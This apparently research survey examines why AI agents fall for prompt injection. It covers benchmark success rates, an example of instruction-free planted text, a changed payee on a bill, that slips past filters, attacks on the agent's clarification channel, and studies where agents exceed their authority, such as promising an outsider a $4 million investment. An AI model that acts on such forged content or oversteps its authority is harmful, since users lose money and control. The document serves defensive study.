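Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted the tasks of two benchmarks by how much the user leaves to outside content. The benchmarks are AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer one with more open-ended tasks. There are three classes:

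- *Fully specified*: the request names the action and all its details, as in the change of address.
- *Parameters open*: the request names the action, but the agent has to find some details elsewhere. For example, the user asks it to pay a bill, and the amount and payee are in a file.
- *Action open*: the request leaves the action itself to outside content, as with the to-do list.

They attacked five small, inexpensive models in two ways. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard text, a message to the assistant that claims to come from the user. In the adaptive attack, a language model revises the planted text over six rounds, learning only how often each version worked. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so one text has to work for every request that leads the agent to that document. On AgentDojo, with no added defense, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

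| Model | Fixed: fully specified | Fixed: parameters open | Fixed: action open | Adaptive: fully specified | Adaptive: parameters open | Adaptive: action open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% | 26.0% | 36.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.4% | 25.2% | 45.8% | 11.0% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.6% | 8.0% | 25.0% | 3.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
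| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Four of the five models show the same order under both attacks. The newer ones resist better overall, but the gap does not close. GPT-5.4-mini almost never gave in to the fixed attack when the request was complete, and gave in a quarter of the time when the action was open. (The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one here because blunt commands work well on undefended models, and Ma and colleagues did not let the attacker reuse them.)

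The action-open column covers only four requests and 24 attack cases, so a single case moves a figure by about 4 points. One of the four requests is to read the content of a web page, which arguably names its action clearly. The classes also come from different settings, since most of the fully specified cases are about travel and none of the action-open ones are. Only the banking tasks include all three classes. There, the adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 13.9% of fully specified cases, 23.2% with parameters open and 66.7% with the action open, but the last figure is six cases out of nine.

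Results on AgentDyn, which has 114 action-open cases, are less consistent. With no defense, the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.1% to 69.4% to 81.6% across the three classes. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 23.6% to 65.5%, then fell to 52.6%. So there is decent evidence that a complete request protects the agent, but weaker evidence that leaving the action open is worse than leaving out details.

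One group of AgentDyn tasks, about everyday errands, showed no such order. GPT-4o-mini fell for more than 66% of attacks in every class. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent had made much the same tool calls whatever the user asked, and so had met about as much planted text each time. This points to another explanation for the other results. An open request may make an agent read more planted text and so fall for it more often, even if each text is no more convincing. The benchmark doesn't separate this from the effect on the agent's beliefs.

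In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) deliberately varied the wording of the request, giving agents that operate a computer through its screen generic, loose and specific versions of the user's instructions. The planted text presented a harmful step as necessary for the task. Without protection, the agent fell for 46.2% of these attacks when running on Qwen3.8-27B and 38.5% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Generic instructions were the easiest to exploit.

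### Planted text that gives no order

Content filters might seem to solve the problem. PIGuard and ProtectAI score each sentence the agent is about to read and delete those that look like injections. DataFilter is a language model that also sees the user's request and returns the material without the instructions it considers planted. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo. The adaptive attack did better:

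| Filter | Model | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.4% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| ProtectAI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 8.4% | 29.2% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
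| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| DataFilter | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.1% | 16.4% | 37.5% |
| DataFilter | GPT-5.4-mini | 1.6% | 5.0% | 16.7% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DataFilter reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 22.6% to 2.3% across all requests. It reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on action-open requests only from 41.7% to 37.5%, a difference of one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 again resisted nearly every attack.

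In one example, the user asks the agent to pay the December bill, and the attacker can edit the file that contains it. The fixed attack adds a message telling the agent to send money first, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of that message. The adaptive attack contains only a bill, which lists a small fee, a date and the attacker's account as payee, with a notice that the payment details have changed. No sentence addresses the agent, so PIGuard lets the whole file through, and the agent pays the attacker and reports the bill as settled.

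The attacker did not need to give an order because the user had already given one. The user said to pay, and the attacker only had to say whom. If the user leaves the action open as well, the attacker can also choose what the agent does, and the planted text can be one more entry on a list of errands. A filter that searches for instructions has little to go on, since the user's real errands are instructions too. (Defenses that restrict the agent's actions mostly avoid this pattern, though for many open requests they do so by letting the agent only read.)

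In the formula, this kind of attack works best when the attacker's goal fits what the user left open. Ma and colleagues paired every request with every attack goal in the same setting, so the figures for open parameters mix goals that fit the gap, such as a changed payee, with goals that don't. An attacker who chose only goals that fit would probably succeed more often than the averages suggest.

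### Asking the user

If missing details make an agent easier to mislead, the agent can ask for them. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker can write to the channel that carries the answer.

The study uses 728 scenarios built from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. Each task has an ambiguous version that leaves out one detail the agent could not find by itself. For instance, a user flying into Los Angeles asks about car rental there, and the ambiguous version omits the city. The agent has a tool for asking the user questions, and a language model playing the user writes the answers.

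Each scenario runs under eight matched conditions, with the same task, environment, attacker's goal and scoring. Four conditions use the complete request. One has no attack, and the other three place the attack in a tool's output, the user's request, or a follow-up message from the user. The other four conditions use the ambiguous request. After the agent asks its question, the run splits into four copies with the same history. One copy gets a harmless answer, and the other three get the attack in an ordinary tool's output, the question tool's output, or a message from the user.

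Sehwag and colleagues mainly compare an attack in tool output under a complete request with an attack in the answer that the question tool returns. They divide the difference between these cases into two parts. The effect of the agent's *state* is the change when the attack stays in ordinary tool output but the agent has had to ask a question. The effect of the *reply channel* is the further change when the attack moves into the answer.

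| Model | Attack in tool output, complete request | Attack in the answer | Effect of state (points) | Effect of reply channel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | +0.2 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | +2.3 | +20.6 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | +5.0 | +28.3 |
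| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | −2.5 | +27.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | −4.6 | +50.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | −7.8 | +26.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | −16.1 | +26.3 |

(The two effects don't add up exactly to the gap between the percentages. The first column covers all 728 scenarios, while everything else covers only those in which the model asked, between 54% and 81% of them.)

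Almost all of the increase in vulnerability comes from the reply channel. Asking a question, by itself, made the two Gemini models slightly easier to attack and several others harder. Part of the reply channel's effect may come from wording, because the simulated user's reply fits the attack to the agent's question and sounds like an ordinary chat message.

The models had some reason to trust the answer, since it came from a tool for asking the user. When the attacker's goal was in the user's own request, o3 carried it out 33.5% of the time, about as often as when it was in the answer. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out 84.5% of the time when it was in the request, less often when it was in the answer, and much less often when it was in tool output. Claude Opus 4.7 carried it out 75.7% of the time when it was in the request and 2.2% when it was in the answer. It still completed 82.9% of the tasks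 in which the answer contained an attack, almost as many as with harmless answers, so a model can use the detail it asked for and ignore the attack.

That works because every poisoned answer in ASPI gave the correct detail and then added an unrelated goal. An agent that asks for a city can discard anything that is not a city. This check would not catch a wrong account number put in place of the right one, a case ASPI does not test.

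The results also assume that the attacker can write to the reply channel. If the user types the answer into the same private window as the request, an outsider normally can't. Sehwag and colleagues describe three ways an attacker's text could still get into the channel. The user might copy the answer from a document the attacker has edited. The agent might ask its question in a shared chat or by email, where someone else can reply. Or the answer might pass through other software that an attacker can influence. ASPI does not measure how common any of these are, so 34.0% is the risk for o3 only once an attacker can write to the reply channel.

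Another problem with using ASPI to argue against asking is that its baseline is a complete request, which an agent doesn't have when its user has left something out. Without asking, the agent can give up, guess, or look for the missing detail in other material, which may also contain planted text. ASPI excludes the last option by deleting only details that the agent cannot look up. If the agent could either ask for a detail or look it up, a developer would want to know whether the answer or the document is easier to forge.

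Sehwag and colleagues also tried a content filter and a restriction on tools. For Gemini 3 Flash, the filter reduced the success rate of attacks through the answer from 35.7% to 27.0%, and the tool restriction reduced it to 23.9%. But the filter also cut the model's completion rate with harmless answers from 55.2% to 24.7%.

### Learning from earlier requests

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by looking at what it has done for the user before. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios with no attacker. In one, a campaign manager named Noah tells his assistant to create or update tasks when his colleague Lena asks. Lena then asks the assistant to change a task's priority, which Noah did not mention, and the correct response is to check with Noah. Her request comes straight after Noah's instruction or after the assistant has carried out one to ten ordinary requests.

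| Model | Acted outside its authority, no history | Acted outside its authority, with history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out over 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. The result is somewhat surprising because the prompt that generated the scenarios describes the opposite danger, that an agent that is used to acting on its own will extend its authority.

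Bayes' rule suggests why history could help. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Noah meant to cover two kinds of action or four. If each of Lena's requests is equally likely to be any kind he covered, the chance that five in a row are all of the first two kinds is 1 on the narrow reading and 1/32 on the wide one. The probability of the wide reading then falls from 50% to 3%. This is only one possible explanation, and it is doubtful that her requests are spread evenly, because she asks for what she needs. Changing a priority is also a mild overstep that some managers would welcome, though other scenarios involve approving expenses or deleting things.

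A further test combined the authorized and unauthorized requests. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an outsider's email and asks the assistant to do two things. In one scenario, an analyst at an investment firm asks it to update a deal tracker, which the managing director allows, and to confirm to a startup's founder that the firm will invest $4 million, which she has not allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the principal added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

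Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that permission for one request led the models to treat the other as permitted too. They did not test the unauthorized request alone, so the models may instead have read the original permission too broadly. In either case, one more sentence from the principal prevented most of the mistakes, as the formula would predict, because that sentence brings $d$ for messages to outsiders close to zero.

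### When does more information make the agent safer?

Questions and history both narrow down what the user might want, but they also give an attacker new places to insert text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who shapes an agent's early interactions could change what it believes it is allowed to do, though they did not test this.

In the arithmetic for Lena, if someone using her account gets the agent to carry out one request of a third kind, and Noah does not notice, the narrow reading can no longer explain the record. The agent would then be treating its own mistake as evidence of what Noah allows. The same could happen over months with an agent that keeps long-term memories. A history is therefore safer evidence if the agent relies mainly on what Noah said and approved, and gives little weight to what Lena asked for and got.

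It matters when an agent asks its user for clarification. Seip and colleagues designed a system that checks each request before the agent starts and returns it to the user if it is too vague. The agent has not yet read anything an attacker could have written, so an attacker can't have influenced the question. An instruction to follow whatever is on the screen fails this check, because other people's content would define the entire task.

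A request can pass without including every detail. Seip and colleagues accept a request to install the package that prints colored output in the terminal, although it does not name the package. The agent may find a name in a forum post, but it can check the name against a source that the post's author does not control. A request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition is harder, since the agent often has only the seller's own description to judge whether the laptop meets it.

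## When can no agent tell a forged sign of intent from a real one?

If an agent has only the seller's description of a laptop, it reads the same words whether or not the laptop matches them. It therefore has to treat honest and dishonest sellers alike, however good its judgment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian formalize this observation as a theorem.

### Two states, one observation

In the example of Michelle's inbox, either Michelle wrote the quoted reply that lets her assistant send confirmations (the genuine state) or the sender made it up (the forged state). We assume that sending the confirmations is right in the genuine state and wrong in the forged one, and that the agent observes exactly the same things in both.

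What the agent observes includes its memory, its history with the user, the output of its tools and the results of any checks it has made. The attacker must be able to produce the forged state by changing only what they control, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.

Write $w^+$ for the genuine state, $w^-$ for the forged one, and $O(w)$ for what the agent observes in state $w$. The agent's policy $\pi(o,a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ after observing $o$. The theorem is

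$$\pi(O(w^-),a) + \big[1-\pi(O(w^+),a)\big] = 1$$

The first term is the chance that the agent acts when it is under attack. The term in brackets is the chance that it wrongly refuses when the permission is real. The proof takes four steps:

1. Both states produce the same observation, $o$.
2. The policy depends only on the observation, so the agent acts with the same probability $p$ in both states.
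3. Its chance of acting under attack is therefore $p$, and its chance of wrongly refusing is $1-p$.
4. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

An agent that always responds to $o$ in the same way has $p=0$ or $p=1$, so it either ignores every real sign or obeys every forged one. An agent that tosses a coin makes each error half the time, so its two error rates still add up to 1. If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand such agents, about five hundred will comply.

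The proof does not depend on language models. It applies equally to a human secretary or a future AI with the same inbox and the same ways of checking. The proof is short because it assumes that two states look identical to the agent, and it follows almost immediately that the agent cannot respond to them differently. The hard question is how often such pairs occur, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that every deployment contains one.

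Some pairs of real and forged signs are easy to find. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, argues that agents should not ignore all instructions in outside material, because some are legitimate, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. A fake website can ask for such a code in the same words as a real one. But an agent that can read mail and not send it cannot face such a pair about sending mail.

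The one half also does not predict how often attacks succeed. Each term is a probability conditional on one state, and the terms sum to 1 even if the forged state is very rare. If one such thread in a thousand is forged, an agent that always acts makes one mistake per thousand threads.

Whether a pair exists also depends on the norm, the standard for which actions are right, which the theorem takes as given. Suppose a permission counts only if Michelle gives it to her assistant directly. Sending is then wrong in both states, because even a genuine remark to a colleague authorizes nothing. No pair exists, and the agent can refuse every time without error. But Michelle then has to tell her assistant things she has already told other people. The assistant in the adaptive attacks had a looser norm. Its instructions listed the user's permissions, verified policies and "common communication norms"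 as grounds for sending, so a quoted remark could count.

### How sure should the agent be?

Every $p$ from 0 to 1 satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't help an agent choose one. The agent also needs to know how probable the two states are and how bad each error would be.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an early Microsoft email assistant that read the message on the user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it waited, asked, or prepared an appointment. LookOut inferred the user's goal from text that other people had written, but Horvitz's model didn't include an attacker. Anyone could make LookOut more likely to open the calendar by emailing the user about lunch tomorrow. This hardly mattered, because the user could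 close the calendar.

Let $B$ be what the user gains if the agent acts with authorization, and $H$ what the user loses if it acts without. Count doing nothing as zero. At a posterior of $p$, acting is worth $pB-(1-p)H$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H} = \frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

The same formula appears in medical decision theory, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer and add that doctors have not used it widely. For an agent, if acting gains 1 when the user has authorized it and loses 4 when they have not, the threshold probability of authorization is 0.8.

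The agent that took the quoted permission at face value estimated a 0.84 probability that its user wants the action. If that estimate is right, the agent should act, because the average gain is about $0.84 - 4\times 0.16 = 0.20$. But the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the permission was forged.

Very little forgery is enough to change the decision. The agent put the chance of seeing such a quotation without authorization at 0.002. The posterior drops to 0.8 when that chance reaches about 0.0026, which happens if an outsider plants a fake permission in one in every 1,600 threads. If the outsider plants one in every 100 threads, the posterior drops to 0.47.

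Language models seem to make this mistake. *The Agent Knew* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to track whether the model considered an action authorized. The probe's reading rose when a planted instruction carried the user's name. In their written reasoning, the models also treated the text as the user's own instruction. One model, gpt-oss, mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the actions it took because of an injection.

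An injection detector could supply the missing probability, but its estimate may be far too low. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on documents that contained a planted but harmless-sounding instruction. Their average estimates of the probability of an attack were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. An agent that used the lowest estimate would be nearly as credulous as one with no detector.

The threshold should also rise with the stakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. In his example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% sure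 the payment is legitimate, but it needs to be 96% sure to approve a $1,000 payment.

An attacker can manipulate an agent's estimate of the stakes as well as its estimate of the probability that the user wants an action. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. An agent that allows for forgery and puts the probability that its user wants a reply at 47% would wait, because the threshold for replying is 80%. But if the email leads it to value replying at 5 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 44% and the agent replies.

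*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) would rule this out by making authorization a strict condition that no expected benefit can outweigh. While authorization is unknown, the agent may ask for it but may not act. This seems right for serious actions, and it defeats the story about the client. But an agent is never completely certain that it has permission, so someone still has to decide what counts as knowing. The natural choice is to accept permissions only from certain places, such as the window where the user types.

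### Which checks remove a pair?

A check removes a pair if it gives different results in the two states, because the agent's observations then differ and the theorem no longer applies to them. Some checks that look relevant give the same result in both states, so they don't remove the pair.

Signed email lets an agent detect some forgeries but not others. DKIM, the standard in the RFC Editor's *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, lets the owner of an internet domain attach a cryptographic signature to a message and so take some responsibility for it. If an outsider pretends to write from the human-resources department's domain, the signature will be missing or wrong, so the agent can detect the impostor. But the standard deliberately separates who signed a message from who supposedly wrote it. kilabit.info's *RFC 5863 DKIM DEVOPS* explains that the signature shows only that the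 signed content arrived unmodified, not that it is valid. If a real correspondent types a fake reply from Michelle into their own email, their mail server will sign the whole message, and the signature will be correct whether or not Michelle wrote the reply.

To tell a forged sign of intent from a real one, the agent would need Michelle's original message, signed by her. Even then, it couldn't tell whether she still means it, because a permission she signed in March keeps its signature after she withdraws it in April. Some of the successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a fabricated user message with a later date to make a real restriction look outdated.

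Provenance, a record kept outside the text of where it came from, has a similar problem. The mail program can accurately mark the whole body of an email as the sender's text. That is useful, but the mark is the same whether the sender quoted Michelle accurately or invented the quote. Michelle's own mailbox is a better record, because any reply she wrote should be among her sent messages, and an outsider normally can't put one there. Checking it would expose most forgeries of this kind, but would also reject a few genuine permissions that she has deleted or sent from another account.

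Records of origin do less for facts. For the travel refunds, the agent could ignore what the claim says about approval and consult the expenses system, where only the department head can enter one. It would then know that the head approved the claim. It would not know whether the head had been shown a fake receipt. (Systems that enforce such rules automatically have costs of their own.)

The agent can also ask Michelle in a window that only she can type in. Her answer, if correct, settles the matter whatever the email contained. With the figures above, asking is worth 0.84 minus the value lost by interrupting her, compared with 0.20 for acting at once. The agent should therefore ask unless that loss exceeds 0.64, or nearly two thirds of what the confirmation is worth. Before the agent read the quotation, when the probability was 5%, asking made sense only if the loss was below 0.05. A surprising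 permission is therefore a good reason to ask, and if the agent does, the attack causes little more than an unnecessary interruption.

Whether asking the user helps depends on what information the agent is missing. *DelegationBench* (2026) has models choose between acting, asking for permission, requesting information and refusing. Michelle knows best what she has permitted, but she may not know whether the department head approved a particular claim. If she guesses, the agent may get a sincere but wrong answer. Asking also doesn't help if the agent's question repeats the attacker's story and she trusts it, or if an attacker can write to the channel that carries the answer.

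In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal first, and in 21.6% of the others. The gap may overstate the benefit of asking, since the agents decided when to ask, and the ones that asked may have been more careful anyway. The 14.0% rate is also high for agents that had a chance to find out what they were authorized to do.

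### Why a perfect model of the user is not enough

Learning what people want has an older and in some ways deeper limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the person's wishes, and a planner $p$, which turns those wishes into behavior, with biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, $p(R)=\pi$, which lists what the person would do in every situation. An observer sees only $\pi$ and wants to recover $R$.

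An agent can't infer a person's reward function $R$ from their policy $\pi$ without further assumptions, because every reward function fits every policy. For any $R$, some planner ignores rewards and always outputs $\pi$. Suppose Michelle answers her manager's emails and ignores newsletters. At least three accounts predict everything she does. She may want to do exactly this and be good at getting what she wants, she may want the opposite and reliably choose the worst option available, or she may want nothing and act from habit.

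Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The perverse account is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of both parts, which adds almost nothing to the program. The account without any wishes is about as short as an account can be, since it only has to contain the policy. They argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible account is longer because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

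So the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption. People evidently share many others, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. This makes the result less alarming for an email assistant than it sounds, because a model trained on human writing is unlikely to conclude that a user who asks for a summary wants the opposite.

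Forgery is a separate problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, so no outsider can add a false entry to it. An agent that reads email has no such guarantee. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the relevant text comes from forgers, the probability of seeing text $t$ when the user's intent is $g$ is

$$P(t\mid g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{user}}(t\mid g) + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{forger}}(t\mid g)$$

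Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns $P_{\text{user}}$. Even if someone solved that problem and the figures of 0.2 and 0.002 described Michelle perfectly, an agent that set $\varepsilon$ to zero would still get 0.84. Conversely, an agent that can authenticate every word Michelle writes still has to work out what she means.

The remedies also differ. An agent cannot separate Michelle's wishes from her way of pursuing them by observing more of her behavior, but it can expose a forged reply by checking her sent mail. Without such a check, the agent has to assume something about the forger. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for agents that learn from a reward signal. If any kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. In the paper's example, a robot gets high rewards for standing in the shower.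 If it suspects a fault and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the faulty one.

### Will agents always fall for prompt injection?

An agent that refuses whenever it can't tell the two states apart never falls for a forgery of this kind. It does wrongly refuse every genuine case, a different failure that may be intolerable. The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than the title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In the text, they more carefully describe a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little.

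The word "always" depends on a corollary. Suppose that for every way of checking claims, at least one action still has an indistinguishable pair. Then whatever checks and policy a developer chooses, one of the two errors will have a chance of at least one half for some action. The corollary follows from the theorem, but its premise is unproven. The informal argument for the premise is that attackers can invent new contexts endlessly, while each check covers only some of them.

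It is very plausible that a general assistant that deals with strangers, and is supposed to act on what they tell it, will face a real and a forged sign of intent that it can't tell apart. Asking Michelle may be the only fully reliable way to check whether she wants something, but an assistant that asks her about everything is not very useful. Such a pair is much less plausible for a narrow agent. If an agent pays refunds based only on entries in a database that outsiders can't alter, and the company's norm is that an entry is sufficient, there may be no such pair.

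The high success rates of the adaptive attacks do not settle this either, because they measure only how often assistants accept forged permission. To see the trade-off, researchers would also have to count how often the same assistants refuse in threads where the user really wrote the quoted permission. A model that resisted more attacks might be better at spotting forgeries, or it might just refuse more often.

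Many current failures also involve attacks that a better agent could recognize. *The Agent Knew* shows this for the standard attack in AgentDojo. A probe trained on examples of agents following injections could identify such actions from the models' internal activity, even for attack goals that were not among the examples. Because the models followed the injections even though this information was available, the result is evidence of a fault in the models rather than an unavoidable limit.

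Others are similarly pessimistic for different reasons. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of the security organization OWASP regards injection as an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the problem may never be fully solved. A new architecture that kept instructions and data apart would address Fogel's concern, but it would not let an agent verify whether the department head had approved a claim.

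*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It gives each prompt a risk score and calls the prompt safe if the score is below some threshold. Suppose the program leaves safe prompts alone and treats similar prompts similarly, and that any prompt can be changed gradually into any other. Then some prompt between the safe and unsafe ones scores exactly at the threshold. The program leaves the safe prompts right next to it unchanged, so it must leave this one unchanged too, and so it cannot make every prompt safe. The result does not apply to filters that reject some prompts or to changes in the model's training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem has no such exceptions, because it depends on what the agent can know and not on how the defense works. The only ways around it are to give the agent better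 evidence or to change which actions count as right.

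## How much corrupted evidence can preference learning tolerate?

An attacker can easily forge a convincing permission if the agent's only evidence is a single quoted sentence. Deceiving the agent is harder if it has seen its user make the same kind of choice a hundred times and the attacker can change only a few of the records. Statisticians have worked on estimation from partly falsified data since the 1960s, and researchers have adapted their methods to learning what people want. Some of the adapted methods come with proofs of how much falsification they can tolerate. Whether they could help an agent that reads other people's text depends on the assumptions behind those proofs.

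### Seventy choices out of a hundred

Suppose an agent has records of 100 choices its user made between A and B, and the user chose A in 70 of them. An attacker who wants to hide this preference has to change 20 of the A's to B's to create a tie, or 21 to make B look like the favorite. An attacker who can only add records needs 40 forged B's for a tie. If the agent has only one instruction to go on, the attacker needs to forge only one.

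An attacker has to rewrite more records to hide a stronger preference. If 95 of the 100 choices favored A, the attacker would have to rewrite 45. In general, if a share $p$ of the records favors A, the attacker has to rewrite a share $p - 1/2$ of them, which is never more than half.

The *contamination model* formalizes this setting by letting an attacker alter up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, called the corruption rate. In the statistician Peter Huber's original version, each data point independently comes from the wrong source with probability $\varepsilon$, as in the last section's mixture of the user's and forger's text. Researchers now often assume a stronger attacker. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker inspect the whole dataset and then change any $\varepsilon N$ of its $N$ entries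 in any way.

An agent that sees 70 A's in 100 records, and knows that up to 20% of the records may be false, can only conclude that the true number is between 50 and 90. If it sees 7,000 A's in 10,000 records, the range is still 50% to 90%, so more records of the same quality do not narrow it. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as records accumulate, but an attacker can make all the false records favor the same option.

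An attacker who can corrupt half of the records can make them useless for learning what the user wants, by making that half look like it came from someone with the opposite preferences. Nothing in the data then shows which half is genuine, so the learner needs either a majority of genuine records or outside knowledge of which ones to trust.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents a well-known method that offers no protection against forged demonstrations, because it assumes that every demonstration comes from an expert acting optimally. The "adversary" is a part of the program trained to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, while the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable. The learned rewards still work when the environment changes.

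### Finding the records that do not fit

A natural defense is to look for records that clash with the rest. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, start from a version of the noisy-choice formula:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, if $R$ is their reward function. Each recorded action has its own $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that serves the same purpose as $\beta$ in the earlier formula. An action with $\alpha$ near 0 is almost no evidence of what the person wants.

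Zheng and colleagues assume in advance that most actions are reliable and a few may be very unreliable. They write an action's reliability as $\alpha = e^{-\gamma^2}$ and give $\gamma$ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how reliable each action is, given its current guess of the rewards, and re-estimating the rewards, with little weight on the unreliable actions.

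In simulated grid worlds where 10% of the routes were close to random, this method recovered the rewards more accurately than one that treated every action as reliable. Zheng and colleagues also used over 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, China, to learn which roads drivers prefer when carrying passengers. About 10% of the training trips were misleading, because the taxi was empty or the driver took an obvious detour. The method again did better than its competitors, but Zheng and colleagues did not prove any limit on how much corruption it can tolerate.

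In their formula, an action with $\alpha = 0$ is completely random. This models a confused driver reasonably well but a forger poorly, because a forger's sentences all support the same false conclusion. In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) criticize the method for this and show how much the difference matters. Their own method gives less weight to demonstrations that make the learned behavior less predictable, but someone has to specify how many demonstrations are trustworthy.

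In a small grid world, this method detected random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones, because random demonstrations do not agree with each other. In two simple control tasks, however, it discarded consistent false demonstrations only when they were a minority. Once they outnumbered the correct ones, the learned behavior was close to random, as it was for every competing method.

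Reweighting can also make matters worse when a method lowers the weight of actions that are unlikely under its current estimate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* that if false records have already distorted the estimate, the next round gives those records even more weight. The next round may also discard genuine records that look unusual. An agent that has believed one forged quotation could similarly treat the user's real restrictions as anomalies.

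### Medians instead of averages

Liu and colleagues avoid weights. Their idea is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose a user has made nine payments of $100 to a supplier, and an attacker changes one record to $10,000, which raises the average to $1,200. Splitting the records at random into three groups of three gives two groups that average $100 and one that averages $3,400. The median of these three averages is $100, however large the attacker makes the false payment.

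This estimate is called the *median of means*. Liu and colleagues apply it to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act as an expert would. Normally the program chooses the policy $\pi$ that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. Instead, they split the records into batches, compute the average loss $\ell_j(\pi)$ in each batch $j$, and look for the policy with the lowest median:

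$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \operatorname{median}_{j}\ \ell_j(\pi), \qquad \ell_j(\pi) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{(s,a)\in B_j} -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

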